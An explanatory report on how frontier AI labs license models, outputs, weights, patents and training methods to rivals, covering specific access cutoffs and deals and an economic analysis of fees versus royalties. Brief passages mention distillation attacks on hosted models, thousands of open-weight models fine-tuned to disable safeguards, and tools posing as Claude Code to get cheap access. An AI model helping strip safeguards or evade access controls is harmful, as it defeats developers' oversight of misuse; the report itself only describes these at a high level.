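# Licensing frontier AI capabilities to a rival, and its effects on competition and safety

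## What exactly would a frontier lab share with a rival?

In December 2026 OpenAI agreed to keep its GPT models available to customers of Grok Build, a coding tool formerly called Cursor that SpaceX bought in August and now sells alongside its own competing Grok models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the new terms put stronger protections around the use of the models and their outputs.

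OpenAI could have sold SpaceX much less or much more than this. A frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) can let a competitor's engineers use a chatbot, or it can hand over the model itself and the methods used to train it. Both are licensing, because a licence is any contract that lets another party use a model, its outputs or the methods behind it on stated terms. A rival is a company that trains competing models, or one that sells competing products and belongs to a company that trains such models. People who argue about whether labs should "share with competitors" often have different items in mind, and an argument about one item can fail badly when applied to another.

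A trained model is a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Training sets these weights, and they determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model and alter it. Most customers never get a copy and instead use the model through an *API* (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program talks to another. The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer, usually at a price per token (a word or a piece of one). *Hosted access* means any use of a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers. It includes chat windows as well as APIs, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists the two separately.

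A model's answers can be used to train another model. In *distillation*, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and picks up some of its abilities without copying its weights. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. To discourage competitors from doing the same, they put an *output restriction* in their contracts, which bars customers from using a model's outputs to build competing models or products.

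With those terms in hand, the possible deals form a rough ladder:

| What the rival gets | What it can do | What it can learn | What the licensor can still observe | Can the licensor withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for its own staff | Use the model for coding, research and office work | How good the model is, and where it fails | Requests and answers, within the contract's privacy terms | Yes, by closing the account |
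| Hosted access resold to its customers | Build the model into a product | The same, plus what customers ask for and which answers they keep | The traffic, but often not the person behind it | Yes, though the customers lose access too |
| Permission to train on outputs | Train a student model of its own | The teacher's answers and, in some deals, its reasoning | The questions, if it hosts the teacher; not the student | Only the supply of new outputs |
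| Weights in the rival's data centre | Run and alter the model without asking | The model's inner structure, but not how its developer trained it | Only what the rival reports or an auditor finds | The legal right, yes; the copy, only if the rival deletes it |
| Patents | Use an invention without fear of a lawsuit | Nothing new, since patents are public | Very little | Yes, in law, if the contract allows it |
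| Training methods and other trade secrets | Build better models of its own | How the licensor makes its models | Almost nothing | No, because engineers cannot unlearn a method |

The order is approximate. A patent licence reveals less than an ordinary API account does, and it is near the top only because labs would normally sell it as part of a larger package.

### Hosted access

Suppose an engineer at the rival asks the model to find a bug, and the model, running on the licensor's servers, sends back a fix. The rival saves some working time and learns roughly what any paying customer learns. *Structured access* (2022), an early case for releasing models this way, noted that the developer can cap queries, which makes it harder to collect enough answers to copy the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) added that a developer serving a model from the cloud can track users and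 monitor for risky behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an example of such monitoring in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it used request metadata to trace one set of accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab.

The rival also shares information if its engineers paste their own training code into a competitor's model, because the code ends up on the competitor's servers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on what customers send or receive. Under its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI may use customer content only to deliver the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, unless the customer agrees to more. The rival still has to trust the competitor to follow these terms.

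When a rival resells access to its own users, this changes what each company can see. The owner of a coding tool handles the traffic between the user and the model, so it can see the request, the answer, and whether the user kept the answer, which is valuable information about what people want from a model. The licensor may see one very large account without knowing who is using it. Some of the licensor's safeguards (the filters, monitoring, account checks and trained refusals that limit harmful use) then depend on the rival's cooperation. For instance, when someone misuses an end-user account, OpenAI first asks its customer, the company providing that account, to suspend it, and steps in itself only if the customer fails to act promptly.

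OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers build products on their models, but Anthropic's terms restrict competitors more broadly. OpenAI forbids using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. Anthropic forbids using its services to build "a competing product or service", including training competing models, unless it expressly approves. Read literally, this means a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's own would need approval to run on Claude. The same tool could run on GPT under OpenAI's standard terms, as long as nobody used the outputs to train a competing model.

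Hosted access is technically easy to switch off. Anthropic can end its standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and can suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules on competing use. Large customers negotiate their own terms. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited window to cancel after a change of owner, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), and OpenAI's notice of 28 August proposed a shutoff on 12 November.

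Under both labs' standard terms, however, the customer owns the outputs, and closing the account does not delete the answers the customer has already saved. A rival that kept millions of them still has the data for distillation, and only the output restriction prohibits that use.

### Permission to train on outputs

A lab can also waive the output restriction for a price. Even the standard terms contain a small gap: OpenAI lets customers train models that sort or classify data, provided they keep those models to themselves, and lets them use outputs to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.)

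Apple has a much broader permission from Google, if the press reports are right. The Information reported that Apple may use Google's Gemini model to produce smaller models, including some that can run directly on Apple's devices. According to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026), Apple has Gemini perform a series of tasks and explain its reasoning for each, then trains the smaller model on both the answers and the reasoning. The smaller model can then imitate the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* remarked that Apple is paying for what Chinese companies allegedly do in secret.

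If a deal like this ended, the licensor could stop supplying new answers, but the student model would keep working. A contract could require the rival to delete that model, though the licensor would have a hard time checking for other models descended from the same data.

### Weights in the rival's data centre

The Apple deal reportedly reaches this rung as well, since The Information described Apple as having complete access to Gemini in its own data centres. "Complete access" could mean a readable file of weights or a sealed copy that Apple can run but not open, which would reveal much less. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI, compares someone who can only query a model to a tester who can only crash a car, and someone with the weights to a tester who can also inspect every component.

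A rival that can read a model's weights can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. Most of the evidence on this comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and notes that nobody can centrally monitor how people use such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a company hosting a closed model can roll out a fix to every user, but an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that anyone will install one.

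Unlike a public release, a private licence has a single, known licensee with a lot to lose, and the licensor can audit or sue it. But if the licensee ignores the contract, the licensor cannot turn the model off remotely. It may also see very little of how the model is used. Google has confirmed that it will not receive Apple's user data (AppleInsider, *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data*, 2026). This protects the privacy of Apple's customers, but presumably also means that Google cannot watch for misuse as it could on its own API.

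### Patents and trade secrets

A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention for a limited period, in exchange for publishing how the invention works. A rival can therefore read the patent for free, and a licence only removes the threat of a lawsuit.

Trade secrets have value because outsiders do not know them. In AI, they include how a lab prepares its data, which training runs failed, and what settings made the successful ones work. Sharing these methods helps a rival build the next model, if it can afford the computing power, whereas sharing weights gives it the lab's current model.

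The best public example is Microsoft's licence from OpenAI. The terms that OpenAI (2025) announced define "research" as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, along with models meant only for internal use. Microsoft's rights to research were to last through 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), whichever came first. Microsoft also kept its rights to model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which fell outside "research". This one licence therefore covered most of what a lab could share. It also allowed for Microsoft using OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, subject to limits on computing power that OpenAI described as far above what was used to train the leading models of the day.

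The two companies revised the deal in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to models and products would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention research methods.

A contract can oblige a licensee to keep a secret and stop using it, but these obligations are hard to enforce. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard confidentiality terms both exempt anything the other party developed independently, and a licence for training methods would probably include a similar exemption. If the rival's next model improved, the licensor would have to prove that the improvement came from the licensed method rather than from the rival's own research.

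### Reversible and irreversible sharing

Sharing is *reversible* if the licensor can end the rival's use of a capability by its own action, such as closing an API account. It is *irreversible* if the rival keeps the capability whatever the licensor does. A contract can end the rival's legal right to use a model however the model is shared, but the licensor can cut off actual use only if it still runs the model. A licensor that starts with hosted access can therefore change its mind later, but it has to judge its partner correctly before handing over readable weights or training methods.

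### Who counts as a rival

The rival could be one of several kinds of company. The large AI companies do business with each other, and the same firm can be a supplier in one deal and a competitor in another.

After their 2025 deal, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to OpenAI. It also hosted OpenAI's models, licensed its technology and gained the right to pursue AGI alone. Google trains Gemini, but it also rents computing to OpenAI, under a deal that Directions on Microsoft (2026) described, and sells access to Claude through its cloud. Anthropic (2024) has applied its ban on competing use to those cloud customers. A cloud host like Google runs the weights of competing models on its own machines but has no licence to exploit them, so where the weights are stored matters less than who can read them and what the contract permits. SpaceX sells computing to Anthropic, reportedly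 for $1.25 billion a month, a figure that Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* attributes to TechCrunch.

How many customers a lab loses by licensing its capabilities depends partly on how much of its business the licensee competes for. A phone maker that wants a better voice assistant takes few customers from a lab that sells coding tools, while a direct competitor in coding models might take many with the same access.

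### Safety information and export licences

Labs also share information that does not make anyone's model more capable. Anthropic passes technical indicators of distillation attacks to other labs, cloud providers and authorities, which helps competitors spot fraudulent accounts. Incident reports and testing methods mostly belong in the same category. The boundary is not always clear, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

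Outside safety testers also need access to models, and sometimes that access must be deep. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels, from "black-box" access with minimal information to "white-box" access with comprehensive information. The deepest level can expose as much of a model as a weights licence would, but a tester has permission only to look for dangers, not to build products or train competing models.

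"Licence" can also mean an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a technology abroad or give certain foreign parties access to it. Anthropic forbids customers to provide its services without an export licence where the law requires one. A foreign rival might therefore need both a contract with the lab and a permit from the government.

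## Which labs have given rivals access, and which have refused?

Most known deals between AI competitors are for hosted access, which is also what labs withheld in the best-known refusals. Only Microsoft and Apple appear to have obtained much more, and neither makes most of its money by selling AI models. Anthropic has made most of the public refusals, although it has also sold several competitors access to its strongest model.

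### Anthropic's refusals

In June 2025 Windsurf, whose coding tool offered models from several companies, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of its direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with less than a week's notice. Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he told a conference.

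Kaplan also blamed a shortage of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) quoted him as wanting to focus on customers who would be working "sustainably" with Anthropic in the future. The two reasons are compatible, since a lab that can't serve everyone has to turn someone away, and it has an obvious reason to choose a customer that may soon belong to a competitor. But Windsurf was still independent at the time, and it said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. OpenAI never bought it. Windsurf's executives went to Google instead, and the company merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software. The technology news site VentureBeat later reported that Windsurf had restored direct access to Claude for its paying users within weeks.

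Even when the cutoff was strictest, users could still run Claude inside Windsurf by opening their own Anthropic account and giving the tool their API key, the password that identifies a customer. Anthropic was therefore still selling to Windsurf's users, though no longer through Windsurf. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI. If so, this arrangement would only partly work, because the requests and answers presumably still passed through Windsurf's software.

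In August 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. WIRED first reported the cutoff. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaching its contract, and a spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and how they handled requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

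This makes the alleged breach a little hard to identify. Anthropic said it would still allow access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", which sounds a lot like those comparisons, but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify. Anthropic's complaint makes more sense if it is about using Claude to write code for a competing model rather than testing Claude against that model. In practice the two overlap, since a lab that learns where Claude beats its own model also learns what to fix. OpenAI said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, and noted that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to the OpenAI API.

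The third refusal came in January 2026, when engineers at xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, found that Claude had stopped responding. They had been using it through Cursor, which neither Musk nor SpaceX owned at the time. The journalist Kylie Robison obtained a memo to xAI's staff in which co-founder Tony Wu relayed Cursor's explanation that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. This public account of Anthropic's motive is second-hand. VentureBeat linked the block to the clause in Anthropic's terms that forbids using Claude to build competing products.

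Wu wrote to his team that losing access to Anthropic's models would hurt their productivity, but that it "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models", according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*.

In the same week, Anthropic blocked OpenCode and similar tools, which had posed as Claude Code so that their users could run Claude on cheap flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic cited technical instability, but developers suspected the real issue was cost. VentureBeat's sources described the xAI block as a separate action, so the OpenCode case is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats competing labs.

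If Anthropic did have a policy of not supplying major competitors, it soon made a large exception. By May 2026 it was renting computing capacity from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, presented this as ironic so soon after the January block. In August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. Anthropic had dropped Windsurf over a mere report of a takeover, but this time its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026).

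Anthropic gave no reason. State of AI offered two guesses. One is that Cursor brings in too much revenue to give up, since its users choose Claude more than any other model family. The other is that Anthropic did not want to enforce its terms against a company it rents computers from. Both are plausible, but State of AI is a content-marketing site and cited no inside source for either. Anthropic's terms let it approve a competing use, so it could keep supplying Cursor without breaking them.

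In August, OpenAI planned to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build's access to its models, but it later reversed that plan. Its December agreement gives Grok Build's customers hosted access to the GPT-6 family at an undisclosed price, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to several competitors before the public could use it. The model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so that they could find and fix such flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

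Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Google is the clearest rival among them, because Gemini competes with Claude for most of the same customers. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft also train their own models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI are not on the list, but Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name there.

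All of this is hosted access. Participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens if participants spent them on nothing else. Participants can use the model through Anthropic's API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three competitors in the programme that also deliver the model to other participants.

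Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos for defensive security work, and said nothing about letting them train on the model's outputs or keep a copy for their own use. It also published a detailed account of the model's security abilities and test results, so a competitor outside the partner programme could learn a fair amount from it for free.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations were joining the programme and that the first group had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Later that month, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, Sherwood News reported. The episode showed how little control customers have over hosted access. According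 to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved it, and also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small number of vetted organisations.

### Google's Gemini in Apple's models

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on 12 January 2026. In a joint statement published by Google (2026), they said the next generation of Apple's foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that a company adapts for many products, will be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". These models will power features such as a more personal Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple's AI features will continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system.

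The joint statement confirms less than the press reports claim. If a model based on Gemini runs on an iPhone, Apple must be distributing weights derived from Gemini. But Google could have trained that smaller model and delivered it finished, Apple could have trained it on Gemini's answers, or Google could have given Apple a full copy of Gemini to work on. The statement is compatible with all three, which involve different levels of access. The Information's report of complete access and distillation rights points to the most generous arrangement. However, *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the companies did not disclose technical or financial details when they announced the deal.

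The price and exclusivity of Apple's agreement with Google are uncertain. TechBriefly (2026) repeated earlier estimates that Apple would pay around $1 billion, and cited an unnamed source who said the agreement was not exclusive. If the source is right, Google can offer similar terms to other companies and Apple can use other suppliers. Apple had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before it chose Google.

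Apple trains its own models, but it mostly uses them in its own devices and does not compete with Google for customers who want to buy a frontier model. The two compete much more directly in phones, where a better Siri might draw some users away from Android. So Google has given deep access to a competitor, but not to a competing frontier lab.

### Microsoft's licence from OpenAI

Microsoft's licence is the most extensive on record, because its 2025 terms covered research methods as well as model weights. Microsoft also develops its own AI models, so it is both a partner and a rival.

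Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still runs through 2032, but it stopped being exclusive when the agreement was revised on 27 April 2026. OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching the agreement, as the marketing news site PPC Land explained. It can also sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

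Exclusivity had already become awkward by then, because OpenAI had said it planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft, an independent firm that analyses the company, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. This doesn't show that Amazon has rights like Microsoft's, since a company can host a model without them.

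Money now flows from the licensor to the licensee, which looks odd for a licence. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, at the same percentage as before and with a cap on the total. These payments used to depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Directions on Microsoft interprets the new wording as ending that condition. The licence has no separate price. Microsoft obtained it as part of a much larger relationship, in which it also supplied capital and computing power and became a major shareholder.

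OpenAI's deal with Microsoft is hard to use as a model for other deals because OpenAI gave extensive rights to an early backer rather than selling its weights to a chosen competitor. Microsoft has since gained the freedom to compete with OpenAI more openly. It is also unclear whether Microsoft still receives OpenAI's training methods, because the 2026 announcement refers only to "models and products".

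### A shared licence for patents

Several competing labs have also licensed patents to each other. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech founded the Shared AI License Foundation, or SAIL. The payments company Block and the design software company Figma joined as members, with eBay and TD Bank as board observers, according to the foundation's press release (2026).

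Each member lets the others use its patents on foundation models and supporting software, including training software. The licence is worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive, and members cannot transfer or sublicense it, according to the law firm CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. CMS and the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk call this a patent pool, but the journalist Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, says it is not one because members of a pool normally collect royalties.

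SAIL excludes patents on hardware, user interfaces, applications, and field-specific versions of a model. It also doesn't cover other intellectual property, such as copyright, so membership gives Meta no right to Claude's code, weights or training methods. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined by mid-April.

The members are probably sharing far less than the headline figure of 33,000 patents suggests. Scherer writes that they hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, but the foundation's own press release says only that its members have filed or acquired over 33,000 patent *families* (groups of related patents on one invention) since 2019, and will license those that concern foundation models. Scherer also reports a LexisNexis analysis which found that only about 4.3 percent of IBM's portfolio, 3 percent of Microsoft's and 1.7 percent of Meta's would qualify. If similar percentages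 apply to the 33,000 families, the members are sharing about 600 to 1,400 of them. This estimate is rough because LexisNexis may have counted the portfolios differently.

IBM would supply about 60 percent of the qualifying patents, Microsoft about 32 percent, and Anthropic just 0.3 percent. Anthropic would therefore get protection from lawsuits over many patents in exchange for very few. But it would contribute a larger share of its own small portfolio, about 41 percent of which would qualify.

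### Has any lab given weights or training methods to a direct competitor?

The answer depends on whether Microsoft counts as a direct competitor of OpenAI. The table ranks the cases by how much the recipient got.

| Recipient and supplier | Deepest access | How well established | Does the recipient compete in frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from OpenAI | Weights, plus research methods under the 2025 terms | Company statements | Yes, but it is also a major shareholder and cloud supplier |
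| Apple, from Google | Models derived from Gemini; reportedly Gemini itself and the right to distill it | Joint statement for the first part, press reports for the rest | Barely; it mostly uses its models in its own devices |
| SpaceX, from OpenAI and Anthropic | Hosted access resold through a coding tool | OpenAI's statement; press reports for Anthropic | Yes |
| Google, from Anthropic | Hosted access to Mythos Preview for security work | Anthropic's statement | Yes |
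| SAIL members, from each other | Patents on foundation models | SAIL's press release | Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft do |

No frontier lab is publicly known to have sold weights or training methods to a direct competitor that was not already its investor and close partner. Labs most commonly share capabilities through hosted access, even when they are openly hostile to each other. They rarely permit rivals to train on their outputs, and the one prominent example is known from press reports. SAIL is a single agreement, although it makes patent licences look common.

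This record probably has gaps. Labs rarely publish their contracts, and neither side has much reason to advertise a permission to distill. Refusals may be even harder to count. Anthropic's three cutoffs became news because engineers suddenly lost a tool they relied on, but a lab can decline to sign a contract without outsiders noticing. Most of the public refusals came from Anthropic, but that doesn't prove that Google or OpenAI grants access more often.

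Labs also give rivals access to their models by publishing the weights. In July 2026 Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and dozens of other companies signed a letter in support of open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined within days even though they offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A competitor can download an open-weight model without negotiating, but it gets only what the developer chose to publish, and Google and OpenAI have not published the weights of their best models.

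## When does a leading lab profit from selling to a competitor?

A leading lab profits from selling a licence to a rival if the payments exceed what it loses by making that rival a stronger competitor. Economists call this loss *rent dissipation*. For example, when a rival's coding tool improves because it runs on the leader's model, some customers leave the leader's own tool, and the leader may have to cut prices to keep the rest. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, working paper 1999, journal version 2003) compares this loss with the "revenue effect", the share of the licensee's profit that the licensor collects in payments.

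The market research firm IDC saw this trade-off in OpenAI's August plan to withdraw from Cursor. According to its report *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), OpenAI was willing to give up the revenue from Cursor because withdrawing would strengthen Codex, its own coding tool. OpenAI gave other reasons for the plan.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose two companies sell the same AI service, and the price of a unit is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Supplying a unit costs the leader 20 and the rival, which has older technology, 50. Each company chooses how much to sell, taking the other's output as given (Cournot competition).

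Without a licence, the leader sells about 36.7 units and the rival 6.7, at a price of 56.7. The leader's profit is about 1,344 and the rival's about 44.

Suppose the leader sells its technology for one upfront payment (a *fixed fee*), and the rival's unit cost falls to 20. Each company then sells 26.7 units, the price falls to 46.7, and each earns about 711 before the fee. The leader loses 633 to rent dissipation and the rival gains 667, so any fee between those two numbers leaves both better off. The range is narrow because the two companies together earn only 33 more than before, as much of the benefit goes to buyers through the lower price.

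The result depends heavily on how far behind the rival starts:

| Rival's unit cost before the licence | Leader's profit without a licence | Lowest fee the leader would accept | Highest fee the rival would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 803 | 92 | 167 |
| 36 | 1,024 | 313 | 455 |
| 50 | 1,344 | 633 | 667 |
| 55 | 1,469 | 758 | 700 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 889 | 711 |

If the rival's cost is above 52, no fee makes both sides better off. At 60 the leader already has a monopoly, because a monopolist would also charge 60, which would leave the rival no profit. The cutoff of 52 comes from a general rule in *Licensing with capacity constraint* (Colombo, Filippini and Sen, 2020). For a leader with enough capacity, a fixed fee is worthwhile only if the rival's cost exceeds the leader's by less than two-fifths of the difference between the highest price any buyer would pay (here 100) and the leader's own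 cost (20). Two-fifths of 80 is 32, so the cutoff is 20 plus 32, or 52.

*On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) found the same pattern in a model where two companies also compete to develop the invention. Under fixed fees, companies do not license major innovations, but equally efficient companies tend to license minor ones.

The leader does much better with a *royalty*, which is a payment for each unit the rival sells. If the leader charges 30 per unit, the rival pays 20 to produce a unit and 30 to the leader, so its cost is still 50. Neither company has a reason to change its output, and the price stays at 56.7. The leader collects 30 on each of the rival's 6.7 units, or 200 in total, which raises its profit from 1,344 to 1,544. The highest possible fixed fee would raise it to only 1,378. A royalty can also be profitable when no fixed fee is. If the rival's cost were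 55, a royalty of 35 would bring in about 117.

Wang (1998), in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model*, found that a leader can earn more from a royalty than from a fixed fee because the royalty preserves its cost advantage over the licensee. Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees Versus Royalties and the Private Value of a Patent*, found that an inventor that sells no products, and so has no such advantage to protect, earns more from a fixed fee.

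A royalty of exactly 30 leaves the rival no better off than before, so in practice the two would probably agree on a lower one. But the leader needs a royalty of at least about 18.6 to do as well as it would by refusing to license. At a royalty of 10, it would end up with 1,100, well below what it earns by refusing.

### Per-token prices and copies of the weights

Hosted access at a price per token resembles a royalty. The rival pays more as its customers use the model more, and the leader keeps what remains after the cost of running the model. A one-time sale of weights resembles a fixed fee, because the rival can serve each additional customer for little more than the cost of its own computing. The leader could also charge for weights by use, but it would have to trust the rival to report its usage accurately.

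This would explain why labs sell tokens to direct competitors but are not known to sell them weights. It isn't strong evidence for the theory, though, because a lab that was only worried about losing control of its model would do the same.

A standard price list may charge a rival less than the break-even royalty. An ordinary customer, such as a bank, takes no business from the lab, so any price above the cost of serving it is profitable. If the lab sells to a rival at the same price, it may lose money overall because the rival takes some of its business. The lab could charge the rival more, or it could forbid competing uses, as Anthropic's standard terms do.

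The comparison with royalties and fees has limits, most obviously because it leaves out quality. In the example, both companies sell the same thing, and the better technology only makes it cheaper. AI customers also pay for better answers, and for some jobs a model that fails too often is useless at any price. A rival's product may also reach people the leader's own product would not. If OpenAI refuses to supply a coding tool whose users like its interface, some of them will move to Codex, but others will keep the tool and switch to Claude, and OpenAI will lose the revenue from them.

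The leader's choice also depends on its computing capacity. Colombo and colleagues show that a licensor with very little capacity prefers a fixed fee, because it has few sales of its own to protect and can earn more by making the licensee as profitable as possible. In the worked example, this happens if the leader can supply fewer than 15 units. In their model, the licensee produces its own units, whereas hosted access uses the leader's servers. A lab short of chips therefore has another reason to prefer selling weights, or to turn the rival away, as Anthropic did with Windsurf.

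The rival might also pay in computing power, which IDC too considers a plausible reason for Anthropic's decision to keep supplying Cursor.

A normal royalty doesn't account for what the rival learns, such as by distilling the model's answers. *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1999) offers a simple way to think about this loss. Suppose the leader collects 200 in royalties, and the next generation of the product will be worth 5,000 to whichever company develops it first. If access to the current technology raises the rival's chance of developing it first by 5 percentage points, the leader loses 250 on average, which is more than it collected.

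Models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 within about two months. A rival would pay less for a model that will soon be second-best, but the leader also risks less by selling it, and the rival has to buy again when the next one comes out. This is less true of training methods, which may still be useful for later models.

### When other labs sell a similar model

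The worked example has only one possible licensor. When there are several, one of them may license even though they would all earn more if none did.

Arora and Fosfuri explain how this happens, and the same invented market can illustrate it. Suppose now that two labs each have a unit cost of 20, and a newcomer can enter only with a licence from one of them. For simplicity, the licensor takes all of the newcomer's profit. If neither lab licenses, each earns 711. If one does, the three sellers earn 400 each. The licensor also collects the newcomer's 400, for a total of 800, while the other lab drops to 400.

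The second lab can now do better by licensing a newcomer of its own. With four sellers, each earns 256, so each lab collects 512 from its own sales and its licensee's. That is more than the 400 the second lab would earn without licensing, but less than the 711 each lab earned before either granted a licence. A monopolist would not grant the first licence, because its total would fall from 1,600 to 1,422. When there are two labs, part of the profit lost to the added competition is the other lab's, and the licensor has no reason to care about that part.

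A leading lab profits most from licensing to a competitor when its products are close substitutes for other labs' products. If the labs' products appeal to different customers, a newcomer using one lab's technology mostly takes business from that lab. Arora and Fosfuri therefore predict less licensing in markets where products differ more.

*The Licensing Dilemma* (Fosfuri, 2006) tested these ideas on large chemical companies, across 107 products from 1986 to 1996. Companies licensed less when they had a larger share of a product's market, and when their technology gave them a more distinctive product. Licensing at first increased with the number of potential suppliers and then decreased, presumably because a crowded market leaves little profit for a licensor to collect.

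One of Fosfuri's cases is ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze. Union Carbide, the largest producer, at first did not license its process. Scientific Design, an engineering firm that did not make the chemical, licensed its own process aggressively. Shell used and licensed a third process, and Union Carbide eventually began to license selectively. Fosfuri attributes the more open policies of Shell and Union Carbide to pressure from Scientific Design.

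How well this carries over to AI depends on what the lab is selling. A chemical company that buys a license to a process learns to run it in its own plant, which is closer to receiving a model's weights than to buying tokens. But AI labs face the same basic problem. If OpenAI refuses to supply the maker of a coding tool and Anthropic agrees to, OpenAI faces the same competitor without the revenue. As Fosfuri acknowledges, this argument applies only when the alternative is roughly as good. A company with clearly better technology may still prefer to keep it to itself, even while others license out inferior versions.

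### Licensing to discourage a rival's research

A leader might also license because a rival that can buy a good technology has less reason to develop its own. According to Choi, Gallini (1984) makes this argument in *Deterrence by market sharing*, where the leader gives up part of today's market to make the rival less likely to overtake it. The memo to xAI's staff about losing Claude is consistent with this argument, since it discusses building coding models in-house.

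Choi objects that this assumes every company is equally able to innovate, whatever technology it has now. But a licensee often uses what it learns from the licensed technology to build something better, which Choi calls the "boomerang" effect. Ampex, which introduced the first commercially viable videotape recorder in 1956, licensed its technology widely. Sony was the first to mass-market home video recorders, and by the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the consumer market. Similarly, according to Fosfuri, RCA licensed its colour television technology to Japanese companies for use only in Japan, but they soon competed with it in the United States.

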